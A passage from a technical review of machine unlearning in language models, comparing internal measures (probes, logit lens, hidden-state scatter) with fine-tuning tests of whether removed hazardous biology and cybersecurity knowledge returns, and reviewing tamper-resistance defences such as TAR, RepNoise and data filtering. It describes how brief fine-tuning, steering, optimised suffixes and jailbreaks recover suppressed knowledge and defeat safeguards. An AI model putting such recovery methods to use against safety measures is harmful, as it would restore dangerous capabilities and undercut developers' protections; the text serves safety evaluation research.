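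Ataee and Triantafillou calculated the score for 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, once on the forget set and once on Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned each version with the same settings on 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows nine of the results. Each WMDP score is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores, which is 57.0% for the original model.

| Method | Change score, forget set | Change score, Wikipedia | WMDP before fine-tuning | WMDP after fine-tuning | Recovered share |
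|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.03% | 0.21% | 56.9% | 57.2% | (no loss) |
| DPO | 7.60% | 0.22% | 51.7% | 57.6% | 111% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 1.85% | 40.2% | 56.2% | 95% |
| SimNPO | 6.56% | 2.20% | 38.8% | 56.1% | 95% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 0.24% | 29.4% | 56.8% | 99% |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43% | 0.50% | 26.3% | 56.5% | 98% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 15.26% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 2.81% | 11.40% | 25.6% | 25.8% | 0% |
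| LoKU+FILA | 14.21% | 12.20% | 23.5% | 24.6% | 3% |

ATU trains the model to move its hidden states away from the forgotten concept, but in this experiment it changed almost nothing. Two methods not shown in the table also changed almost nothing: Adaptive RMU, a variant of RMU, and LoKU+FILA, which trains an adapter on the weights that matter most for the forget set.

Across all 11 models, the change score on the forget set had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the number of points that fine-tuning recovered (p = 0.030). A rank correlation compares two orderings and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The models that unlearning had changed most thus tended to recover the most points. A large internal change is therefore not a sign that knowledge is gone, and Ataee and Triantafillou do not claim that it is.

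The last three models in the table need separate consideration because unlearning ruined them. They scored 24% to 27% on general exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, while the other eight models scored 61% to 66%. LoKU+FILA had the highest change score of all but regained only 3% of its loss. This low recovery does not show that unlearning removed the knowledge, because a broken model fails the WMDP questions whatever its weights still contain, and brief training on biology and cybersecurity texts may not repair it. The change score on Wikipedia text identifies these broken models, but an ordinary exam does so just as well.

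Without the ruined models, the rank correlation is 0.68 (p = 0.062), but it comes from the difference between two groups. Three of the remaining eight models had barely changed and had nothing to regain. The other five had change scores between 6% and 8% and regained nearly everything. Among these five, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is −0.30, but five models are too few for this to be evidence of a relationship in either direction.

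The WMDP score before fine-tuning is a much better predictor. Ranking the eight intact models by points lost in unlearning gives the same order as ranking them by points regained (a rank correlation of 1), because fine-tuning returned every model almost to the original score. The five models that had lost knowledge therefore recovered nearly the same share of it, which leaves almost no variation for an internal score to predict.

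The fine-tuning used texts from the forget set, so it may have retaught the models some of the material. The three models that had lost nothing gained at most 0.6 points from fine-tuning, which suggests that the 50 documents add little to a model that already knows the material, though they might add more to one that doesn't.

Results from other models show further limits of the score. On Zephyr, gradient ascent and gradient difference seemed to damage the model equally, giving the same WMDP scores and about 26% on the general questions. After fine-tuning, the gradient ascent model regained 16.5 points, or 55% of its loss, while the gradient difference model regained 0.3 points. A collapsed model can therefore still have a lot of recoverable knowledge. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model from Alibaba, the change score put Adaptive RMU among the methods that had changed nothing. But Adaptive RMU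 had lowered the biology score from 81.5% to 74.5%, and fine-tuning recovered about six points on average across the two subjects.

The full TRIAGE evaluation, an internal measure, takes longer than the fine-tuning test whose result it might predict. The evaluation took two to three hours for each of the smaller models, while fine-tuning on 50 documents should take less than the 10 to 15 minutes it took to unlearn one of them.

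### How far hidden states scatter

In November 2026, Peleg and colleagues proposed a score that requires neither gradients nor the original model. Like Seyitoğlu and colleagues' steering vectors, it uses the differences between a model's hidden states for a question and for a copy with the names replaced. They reasoned that these differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

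To measure the scatter, Peleg and colleagues divide the questions into ten groups, average the differences within each group and scale each average to length 1. With $d_b$ for the resulting direction of group $b$ and $B$ for the number of groups, the score is

$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{b \neq b'} \lVert d_b - d_{b'} \rVert^2.$$

The score is 0 if all the directions are the same and 2 if they are all perpendicular. For Llama-2-7B, it was 0.80 on questions about Harry Potter and 1.54 on questions about TOFU's invented authors, which the model had never seen. All ten models tested had a lower score for Harry Potter than for the invented authors.

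However, this comparison may not measure knowledge. All the Harry Potter questions concern one series and repeat the same few names. The 100 TOFU questions were a random sample from a set about 200 authors, so they probably concern around 80 different people. Replacing 80 names should produce more scattered differences than replacing "Harry" repeatedly, even in a model that knows all the authors well. Questions about 80 real authors would be a better control.

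Peleg and colleagues calculated several such measures for models unlearned with five methods, and compared them with how much different tests recovered. Besides steering, they tried putting five example questions with answers before each question, and adding an optimised string of tokens, called a suffix, after it. The table gives the rank correlations across 44 or 45 models. "Spread" is an entropy that is higher when the vectors extend along many directions than when they are concentrated along a few.

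| Internal measure | Recovery with examples | Recovery with steering | Recovery with suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of group directions | −0.51 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Spread of the differences | −0.22 | +0.48 | +0.22 |
| Spread of the hidden states | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.45 |

More scatter goes with less recovery from examples, but for steering and suffixes the strongest correlations are positive. If scatter meant that knowledge was missing, the correlations should be negative in every column. Peleg and colleagues suggest that examples need one coherent direction in the hidden states, while steering and suffixes have more to exploit when the states are spread out. They have not tested this explanation. Until someone does, a high scatter score could mean that a model is safe or vulnerable, depending on the test.

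The correlation with the examples is the most stable of the three. Leaving out one model at a time did not change its sign, and it remained significant when Peleg and colleagues used only the models that met their standards for unlearning. But the examples recovered hardly anything. They changed the unlearned models' scores by between −12 and +8 points, which is at most three of the 25 questions per model.

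Part of this correlation may also come from the choice of subjects. Before unlearning, Shakespeare had the least scatter in every model. After unlearning, it also had the largest average gain from the examples, at nearly four points, while the average was zero for Star Wars and slightly negative for Harry Potter. A difference between Shakespeare and the other subjects could therefore produce a correlation that has little to do with how thoroughly a model was unlearned. Comparing methods within one subject would avoid this problem but would leave only about 15 models to compare.

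Peleg and colleagues found stronger correlations, reaching −0.89, when they examined each layer separately. They searched 4,224 combinations of layer, measure and test, with only 11 to 15 models. Some of the correlations remain significant after correcting for the number of combinations, but they need to be confirmed on new models.

A simpler measure, the similarity between the unlearned model's hidden states and the original model's, gave more consistent results. Greater similarity was associated with more recovery for all three tests, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.43, although only those for steering and suffixes remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Computing the similarity requires the original model.

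None of these experiments included fine-tuning. The same scores can have opposite relationships to recovery by steering and recovery by examples, so we can't infer from either how they relate to recovery by fine-tuning.

### Training a model against probes

Correlations between methods can't show whether making knowledge harder to read from the hidden states also makes it harder to recover. A training method called PARS, from Reisizadeh and colleagues' September 2026 paper on generative probes, is closer to an experiment on this question. It is NPO with an additional term. While probes at four layers learn to write out the forget set from the hidden states, the model learns to make them fail:

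$$\min_\theta \Big[L_{NPO}(\theta) + \alpha L_{retain}(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{\ell} L^{(\ell)}_{probe}(\theta, \phi^*)\Big].$$

Here $\phi^*$ denotes the best probes for the current model, $L^{(\ell)}_{probe}$ is the loss of the probe at layer $\ell$, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms. The probe loss is subtracted, so the model's loss falls when the probes do badly. If fine-tuning depends on readable hidden states to recover knowledge, a model trained this way should recover less than one trained with NPO alone.

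Reisizadeh and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the unlearned models on part of the forget set and scored them again. The table gives the percentage of correct TOFU answers, the overlap with the wording of the forgotten BBC articles in MUSE, and the score on questions about them. SAM is a version of NPO designed to withstand small changes to the weights.

| Method | TOFU before | TOFU after | Wording before | Wording after | News questions before | News questions after |
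|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | – | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 22.4 | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 26.4 | – | – | – | – |
| SAM | – | – | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 20.4 | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

On TOFU, training against probes gave no advantage after fine-tuning. PARS and NPO both ended at 20.4, but PARS had started lower, so it regained 7.4 points and NPO only 1.8. Even before fine-tuning, 13% of the PARS model's answers still implied the truth, although the paper describes its forgetting on TOFU as perfect. When the experimenters sampled 64 replies to each question, its leakage score was 73.7, compared with 84.3 for the original model.

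A memorisation score would also have given a misleading prediction for the same model. Reisizadeh and colleagues calculated this score from the probabilities that each model assigns to the words of the forget set, where lower values are supposed to mean less memorisation. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. By this measure PARS had forgotten far more than any other method, yet it did no better than NPO after fine-tuning. Such an extreme value is itself suspicious, because a model that had never seen the invented authors should not assign such low probabilities to sentences about them.

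The news articles are better evidence for PARS. After fine-tuning, its overlap with the original wording was 26.8, against 41.3 for SAM and 41.5 for NPO, and it also scored lowest on the questions. PARS did not lose more general ability than NPO, since the two had almost the same score on the articles they were meant to keep. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that PARS reduced recovery of the wording by 61% and of the answers by 19% relative to SAM, but the scores in their table give reductions of only 35% and 10%.

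Some of the wording that returned must have come from the fine-tuning itself. SimNPO ended at 78.9, well above the original model's 56.3, so it had learned text that the original could not recite. All the models received the same training, which makes the comparison between them fair, but PARS may have scored lower because it learns new text more slowly, not because its weights contain less of the old text. Fine-tuning the models on MUSE's holdout articles could test this. If PARS also learned those more slowly than NPO did, its lower score on the forgotten articles would be weak evidence of what its weights had kept.

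## Why hidden-state readings and fine-tuning disagree

Linear probes and the logit lens found almost nothing in RMU models, although brief fine-tuning restored most of their biology score. The opposite happened in the image experiment by Yong and colleagues, where a probe recognised 75% of the forgotten aeroplanes in the Amnesiac network, but retraining on five pictures restored none of the network's ability to name them. These results need not contradict each other, because a probe tests what the model computes for a single input, while fine-tuning changes the weights and tests what they can then produce.

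Deeb and Roger write that linear probes may recover information in the activations (hidden states) but are not powerful enough to detect information in the weights. They give the example of the unlearning method RMU, where jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) can still extract knowledge that the probes miss.

The relationship runs in only one direction. A model computes its hidden states from the prompt and the weights, so any information about a fact $Y$ that is not in the prompt $x$ must come from the weights. In the notation of Deeb and Roger's definition of removal,

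$$I(h_\ell(x); Y) \le I(U(\theta); Y).$$

The hidden states can contain information about the fact only if the weights do, but the weights can contain the fact even when the hidden states lack it.

### Answers that the model computes but does not output

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) gives a harmless example using *Gemma 3*, an open model from Google. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits hidden states into many separate features, to find one feature specific to French. Suppressing this feature stopped the model from writing French, but the model still understood French and did as well as before on MMLU. Someone who tested only whether it wrote French would have wrongly concluded that it had lost the language.

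Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a theorem about how an output layer can hide information in this way. Let $R$ be the final hidden state and $W$ the output layer's weights, so that the logits are $WR + b$, where $b$ is a list of constants. A direction $v$ of length 1 is $\varepsilon$-insensitive if moving $R$ one unit along it changes every logit by nearly the same amount $\lambda$:

$$\min_\lambda \max_i \big|(Wv)_i - \lambda\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

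Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, movement along $v$ has no effect on the output.

Now let $S$ be the answer that unlearning should hide, $C$ the text so far and $Z$ the next token the model samples. The theorem divides the hidden state's position along $v$ into a part $\mu_S$ that depends on the answer and random noise with variance $\tau^2$. It then gives two bounds:

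$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

The entropy power $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ is spread. The left-hand bound means that the hidden state holds more information when the answer moves it further relative to the noise. The right-hand bound limits what a sampled token can reveal. Switching from one possible answer to another changes the differences between logits by only a small multiple of $\varepsilon$, so the token probabilities stay almost equal. Because $\varepsilon$ depends on the output layer and $\mu_S$ on the layers below, the output may reveal nothing about the answer, no matter how much information the hidden state contains.

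Suppose a hidden state has two entries, $(x, y)$, and the model has to say whether a lighthouse on an invented island is on the north or south coast. Unlearning has set $x$ to zero, but $y$ is still $+1$ for northern lighthouses and $-1$ for southern ones. The output layer computes

$$\text{north} = x + 5y, \qquad \text{south} = -x + 5y.$$

Both logits are 5 for a northern lighthouse and −5 for a southern one, so the model always gives each answer a probability of 50%. A probe that reads the sign of $y$ still gets every lighthouse right.

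A slightly less perfect output layer might have logits of $x + 5.1y$ for north and $-x + 4.9y$ for south, so that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The right answer then has a probability of 55%. If half the lighthouses are on each coast, a sampled answer reveals about 0.007 bits of the one bit in the hidden state, within the theorem's limit of 0.014. But the right answer always has the higher logit, so the model would get every question right if scored by its highest logit, as Łucki and colleagues did.

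The theorem therefore limits what one sampled token reveals, but not what the logits reveal. *What do your logits know?* (2026) studies how much of the information in hidden states survives the conversion to logits. Sampling many answers can also uncover small differences in probability. On questions about the forgotten news, Reisizadeh and colleagues' NPO model scored 41.3 with one reply per question but 90.9 when they measured leakage over 64 sampled replies. The original model scored 63.7 and 96.4. Part of this rise may be luck, because a model that had never seen the articles would also guess some short answers correctly in 64 attempts.

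The theorem's assumptions don't fit a language model exactly. The theorem requires noise that is independent of the prompt, but a model computes its hidden state deterministically from the prompt. Also, $N(\mu_S)$ is zero whenever the list of possible answers is finite, such as four letters, and the lower bound then guarantees nothing. Neither problem undermines the basic idea, since the lighthouse example needs no noise and has only two answers.

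It is unclear how often real unlearning works this way. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods hide knowledge mainly through an insensitive output layer, but report no measurements of $\varepsilon$. Zephyr's vocabulary has far more tokens than its hidden states have entries, so probably no direction changes all the logits by exactly the same amount. RMU doesn't change the output layer's weights, so it can't have made that layer less sensitive.

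Suppression may also happen in the last few layers before the output. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared hidden states before and after unlearning in five languages and found them very similar through the first two thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger change for Chinese, and sharply different after that. The paper concludes that the encoding of the sensitive knowledge is largely intact. This is plausible, but similarity alone is weak evidence for it. Deleting an answer-specific component that is perpendicular to the rest of the hidden state and a tenth as long would still leave a cosine similarity of 0.995 between the original and changed states. Probing the earlier layers for the answers would be a more direct test.

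### Answers that the weights could produce but the model does not compute

RMU seems to cause the opposite problem. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that RMU's random vector swamps the hidden states at the input to layer 8. In the original Zephyr, the logit lens can't read the answers until layer 19. The twelve layers from 8 to 19 still have their original weights but receive a badly distorted input. If they need a clear representation of the question to work out the answer, they will fail, and hidden-state readings at any later layer will recover little.

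Suppose a neuron in layer 12 stores the fact that a lighthouse is on the north coast. It writes "north" into the hidden state whenever the first entry of its rescaled input is above 0.5. In the original model this entry is 0.6, so the neuron writes "north". After RMU, the random vector dominates the input, and rescaling shrinks the first entry to 0.03. The neuron now writes nothing, although its weights haven't changed. To recover the fact, fine-tuning only has to stop the lower layers from adding the random vector, and it can do this without any text about lighthouses.

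Part of this account follows from RMU's design, which leaves the weights above layer 7 unchanged. Given the original model's hidden states, those layers would reproduce its answers exactly. It is less certain how many of the biology facts those layers store. The lens finds an answer only once its representation lines up with the output layer, so the model could have retrieved the fact much earlier, even in the layers that RMU retrained. The best evidence against large losses in the retrained layers is that direction ablation restored the full biology score without reverting their weights.

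Disrupted computation fits the evidence but has not been established as the mechanism. No one traced individual facts through layers 8 to 19 in the RMU experiments described here.

Prompts also provide some indirect evidence. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* removed each word of a prompt in turn to see which words the model's answer depended on. On news questions, an RMU model relied on much the same words as the original model in 66.7% of cases when it still answered correctly, and in 56.9% when it answered wrongly. On biology questions, the figures were 28.9% and 20.0%.

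These differences are in the expected direction, but they aren't specific to RMU. On news, the average difference across six unlearning methods was 34.2 points, and RMU's was the smallest, although RMU interferes most directly with how the model processes the prompt. The comparison is also partly circular, since a different answer would often depend on different words even without unlearning.

### Why generative probes can still read RMU's hidden states

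The main finding against this explanation is that Reisizadeh and colleagues' generative probes extracted biology content from RMU's hidden states. If the upper layers never compute the answers, the probes should have found little to extract. The finding and the explanation could still both be true in several ways.

One possible explanation is that the generative probe can extract more information from the hidden states. Like a linear probe, it computes each logit as a weighted sum, but it trains on every token of the answer. The model also computes a new hidden state after each token the probe writes, and that state may contain the next part of the answer. Hu and colleagues saw something similar when "Anthony" brought back "Mark". The generative probe's results therefore depend partly on new computation triggered by its own output.

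The answer format may also matter, because RMU could prevent the model from matching a fact to one of four answer letters but leave parts of the fact in the hidden states.

The probes may also have supplied some of the answers from their own training. RMU adds a large random vector but doesn't necessarily delete the smaller entries that identify the question. A trained probe can give those entries more weight and use them to select from the facts it has learned, even if the model computed no answer.

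*Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes controls for telling these possibilities apart, which it used on models in ordinary training. The controls train the same classifier on only a list of the words in the prompt, on random numbers of the same shape as the hidden states, or on the hidden states of a model before any training. If a generative probe for RMU did equally well with only the prompt's words, the hidden states would have added nothing beyond the question. If it did much better with RMU's hidden states, the extra information could still be a general understanding of the question, which only a never-trained baseline could rule out.

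The effect of format is easier to test. An experimenter could train a generative probe and a linear probe on the same questions and have the generative probe write only a letter. A large gap between them would point to how the probes were trained, not to the answer format. Reisizadeh and colleagues changed both the probe and the answer format, so their result doesn't refute the disrupted-computation explanation. It does rule out the claim that RMU leaves nothing useful in the hidden states, unless the probes learned nearly all their answers in training.

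### Fast suppression and slow loss

Most experiments test unlearned models only once, after unlearning has finished. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, tracked hidden states and outputs throughout training. They used small models and an artificial language, so they knew exactly what the models had learned. In the main version, the language has 24 symbols, and each can expand into any of six pairs of symbols. Four rounds of expansion produce a sequence of 16 tokens.

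After a model had learned this language, Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six expansion rules for each symbol from the language and continued training the model on sequences that used only the other three. The training did not directly penalize the deleted rules. At first, half of the rules used in the model's generated sequences were deleted ones, but this share soon fell almost to zero.

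The model's hidden states changed much later than its outputs. Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify a symbol from sequences that used only the kept rules, then tested it on sequences in which that symbol used a deleted rule. The probe could not have learned the deleted rules from its training data, so this is a cleaner test than training a probe on some of the forgotten answers. The probe remained almost perfect long after the model had stopped writing the deleted rules, and its accuracy fell only after orders of magnitude more training steps. The models could also still use deleted rules in a prompt to work out how to continue it, although they wrote the continuation almost entirely with kept rules.

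Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by how the weights move. Their training algorithm makes each update roughly the size of the learning rate, $\eta$. While the updates keep pushing a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance proportional to $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. When the updates point in random directions, they partly cancel and the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Reaching a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to

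$$\frac{1}{\eta} \ \text{for a steady push}, \qquad \frac{1}{\eta^2} \ \text{for random drift}.$$

Tripling the learning rate should cut the number of steps needed for a given change to a third if a steady push causes the change, and to a ninth if random drift does. In experiments at three learning rates, the suppression of the output matched the prediction for a steady push, and the loss of information in the hidden states matched the prediction for random drift. Luo and colleagues also changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very improbable. The hidden states deteriorated on the same schedule, so continued pressure on the output did not erase the information. Pulling the weights back toward their original values delayed or prevented the erasure but did not prevent the suppression.

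To compare this with fine-tuning, they retrained models from different points on the full language and counted the steps until the deleted rules made up 45% of the rules in the output. They did the same for a model trained from scratch, a baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from earlier step counts. Models retrained after their output had changed, but before their hidden states had, relearned the rules at the upper three of the four levels much faster than the model trained from scratch. Models retrained after both had changed relearned only the top level faster. These results come from a single run.

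Relearning began to slow while the probe was still almost perfect. Luo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to continued training, which kept making the deleted rules less probable and so left more suppression to undo. A probe and a fine-tuning test can therefore give different estimates of how much the model has forgotten, even when both indicate that it has kept the knowledge.

A second experiment used a model with 34 million parameters that had learned English and French. During further training on English alone, it stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps. Its hidden states differed between real and shuffled French sentences until about that point, and then the difference began to fade. Retraining from step 100 restored its French almost immediately. Retraining from step 1,000 or later took nearly as long as teaching French to a model that had learned only English. Luo and colleagues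 saw a similar pattern with Turkish in place of French. In larger models trained to write code in one formatting style, they saw it only in some cases.

These experiments suggest that unlearned language models are usually between the two stages, with changed outputs and mostly intact hidden states. That fits many of the recoveries from NPO and refusal training, but not RMU, which changes the hidden states on purpose. The experiments also concern grammar rules and whole languages, not individual facts, and the models lost them because the new training text left them out. An unlearning method that targets particular facts could change the hidden states in ways unrelated to slow random drift.

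### Four combinations of results

A high score on either test is evidence of retained knowledge only if it is clearly above the score of a model never trained on that knowledge. Without that baseline, a high score is evidence only if the test itself is very unlikely to have supplied the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, so a rise in the score may partly reflect what the model learned during the test.

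A high probe score also doesn't mean that the information affects the model's output. As *What do your logits know?* points out, a probe measures only whether the information is available. Fine-tuning may then fail because it doesn't get the model to use that information in its answer. In the table, "high" means above the appropriate baseline, and "low" means not clearly different from it.

| Probe or lens | Fine-tuning | Example | What one can conclude |
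|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Zephyr trained to refuse biology questions, in Łucki and colleagues' tests | The weights still carry the knowledge, and the model still computes answers that it doesn't output. |
| High | Low | The Amnesiac image network, retrained on five pictures | The weights still carry information about the forgotten material, but this fine-tuning did not bring it back into the output. |
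| Low | High | Zephyr after RMU, tested with the lens or linear probes | The weights still carry the knowledge, but this reader can't extract it from the hidden states. |
| Low | Low | No complete example here; for invented birthdays after gradient difference, Deeb and Roger report only the low fine-tuning result | Neither test found retained knowledge. It may be gone, or both tests may have missed it. |

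## When fine-tuning recovers little

If an unlearned model's score stays low after fine-tuning, the knowledge may be gone from its weights. But the unlearning method may have made the model harder to train, or damaged it so badly that it can't answer questions on any subject. The evaluator may also have fine-tuned it poorly, for example with too few steps.

Controls can separate these causes. Suppose a model has unlearned the facts about an invented island and still scores 27% after fine-tuning. If the same training also fails on a model known to contain the facts, the evaluator's settings are at fault. If the unlearned model does badly on an ordinary exam, it is damaged. A third control trains the unlearned model on text that states the island's facts and compares it with a model never trained on them. If the facts were removed, the two should learn at a similar pace. If the unlearned model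 learns faster, it has probably kept something, and if it learns more slowly, something in its weights is obstructing the training.

### Models trained to resist fine-tuning

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, deliberately makes a model harder to train. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that has already undergone some ordinary form of unlearning. In each round, they copy the model and fine-tune the copy for several steps on hazardous text, as an outsider might. They then calculate which change to the copy's weights would make it less certain about that text, and apply this change to the model itself. The full objective is

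$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{attack}\big[L_{TR}(attack(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{retain}\,L_{retain}(\theta).$$

$attack(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning. $L_{TR}$ is low when the fine-tuned copy spreads its predictions over many tokens. The retain loss protects general ability, partly by keeping hidden states on ordinary text close to their earlier values. The constants $\lambda_{TR}$ and $\lambda_{retain}$ weight the two terms.

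How long the model resists fine-tuning depends heavily on the choice of $L_{TR}$. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the copy's prediction error, the model learned to make the error explode in the first few steps of fine-tuning, after which the copy quickly recovered. When they trained for uncertainty instead, the model eventually learned to block the copy's recovery throughout the simulated run. Any weights from which fine-tuning goes badly satisfy either objective, whether or not they still contain the facts.

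Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps. They assumed an outsider with limited computing power, who might train for 500 steps. Deeb and Roger point out that TAR is vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. The TAR paper had already shown this vulnerability.

TAR also had the lowest recovery in the comparison by Che and colleagues, scoring only 36% on WMDP biology after the strongest test. Its very poor writing (rated 0.12, against 0.78 for the original model) suggests that the model was damaged, but damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The gradient difference model wrote about as badly (0.13) and had a similar MMLU score (52%, against 54% for TAR), yet its biology score rose to 67%. The difference is more likely due to TAR's training to resist fine-tuning.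 The fine-tuning tests used at most a few dozen steps, far fewer than TAR's developers say it can withstand, so the 36% is very weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Representation noising, or RepNoise, has a more ambitious aim, which is to remove the information that fine-tuning would build on. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, combine three terms:

$$L = L_{harmless} - \beta\,L_{harmful} + \alpha\,L_{noise}.$$

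The harmless term is the ordinary loss on text the model should still handle well. Subtracting the harmful term amounts to gradient ascent on harmful text. The noise term measures, layer by layer, how far the hidden states on harmful text are from random noise. Rosati and colleagues added it because gradient ascent can make harmful text improbable at the output while the hidden states still contain detailed information about that text. Hidden states that were pure noise would contain no such information.

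The original tests measured harmful replies, not knowledge of particular facts. A classifier rated the harmfulness of replies from the chat version of Llama-2-7B on a scale from about 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, the undefended model scored 0.72 to 0.74 and the RepNoise model only 0.12 or 0.13. But a network with random weights reached 0.82 to 0.86 after the same training. Rosati and colleagues consider this network a poor control because it only imitates the training text, but its score still helps explain why the RepNoise model scored so low. A model that had only lost its harmful knowledge should learn to imitate the text at least as easily as a network that never had any. RepNoise must therefore have obstructed the training, at least with the settings in that experiment.

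Deeb and Roger got a RepNoise model from its developers and ran their held-out test on it. They divided the data the model was supposed to have lost into subsets with little overlap, fine-tuned it on some and tested it on others. They searched a wider range of training settings than they had for other methods, and fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy to that of the original model. Che and colleagues also recovered most of what RepNoise had suppressed.

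Such defences also did poorly in 2026 retests. In May, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reported that simple attacks worked against TAR and against SEAM, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. A survey from the same month, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, suggests that defences built into a model before its release may have the same limits against outsiders who adapt their methods.

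### Searching for better test settings

A search of training settings can miss what a wider one finds, so a low score is weak evidence unless the search was thorough. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) searched systematically. They ran nine kinds of tampering test on 21 open models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and test. For each pair, they kept the combination that produced the most harmful replies without lowering the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. *TamperBench* measures whether models still refuse harmful requests, so its results are not direct evidence about removed knowledge, but the problem of choosing settings is the same.

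All 21 models failed, including five with special defences. Each model's worst result was above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests.

The strength of the test also changed which defences looked good. In a weak version of one fine-tuning test, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, a carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. An evaluator who ran only the weak test would have called Qwen3-8B safe and Llama-3-8B doubtful. At full strength, every version of Booster and of a TAR variant scored at least 0.82 on every model, which left little basis for ranking them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found a similar gap across the field. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers found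 that the best methods resisted several hundred.

An evaluator can also train too hard. Without the limit on MMLU-Pro, the search sometimes chose settings that badly damaged the model. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%. An evaluator who looked only at a quiz on the forgotten facts could mistake this damage for removal of those facts.

Some models already perform poorly before the fine-tuning test begins. The TAR model released by its developers scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. In 22% of its replies, it did not give an option's letter, often writing out the option's text instead, and the automatic scoring marked these replies wrong. When a language model graded the replies more generously, the score rose only to 24%, so most of the drop was real. TAR's worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but this may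 partly reflect poor writing, since the scale also rates how specific and convincing a reply is.

### Models pretrained on filtered data

A model that was never trained on a subject is more likely to be ignorant of it than one that had to unlearn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to hazardous biology. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,200 specialised terms, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. A weaker version used a classifier in the final stage of training to readmit documents that contained such terms but seemed harmless. The list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, so some probably remained in the training data.

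The table gives the models' scores on WMDP biology in percent. The questions with shortcuts are those that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| 405 with shortcuts | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| 868 others | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers from the WMDP forget set. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, and O'Brien and colleagues report an advantage of more than a factor of ten over methods applied after pretraining. The longest earlier run they list is 3,000 steps, by Łucki and colleagues. Training on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it rapidly undid circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues tested under the name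 representation rerouting.

This training on hazardous papers is reteaching, which isn't a defect here because the models had nothing to recover beyond the few documents the filter missed. The test therefore measured how much training it takes to learn the subject. The models also had no special training to resist fine-tuning. If a model without the knowledge needs that much text to learn it, an unlearned model that regains its score in 16 steps can't be learning from scratch.

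Two further experiments make damage an unlikely explanation for the filtered models' low scores. One tested whether the filter had deprived the models of practice with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 documents in that format. On the questions without shortcuts, the unfiltered model improved from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model from 33.9% to 35.8%, so the gap remained.

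The other experiment was an open-book exam. The models answered 1,000 questions about biology papers, with or without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so they could understand such questions and find the answers. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. Evaluators could use the same exam on any unlearned model. A model that passes only with the abstract can still understand the questions and find answers, although it may be suppressing what it knows. If a model fails both ways, its closed-book score is poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

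### Distilling an unlearned model

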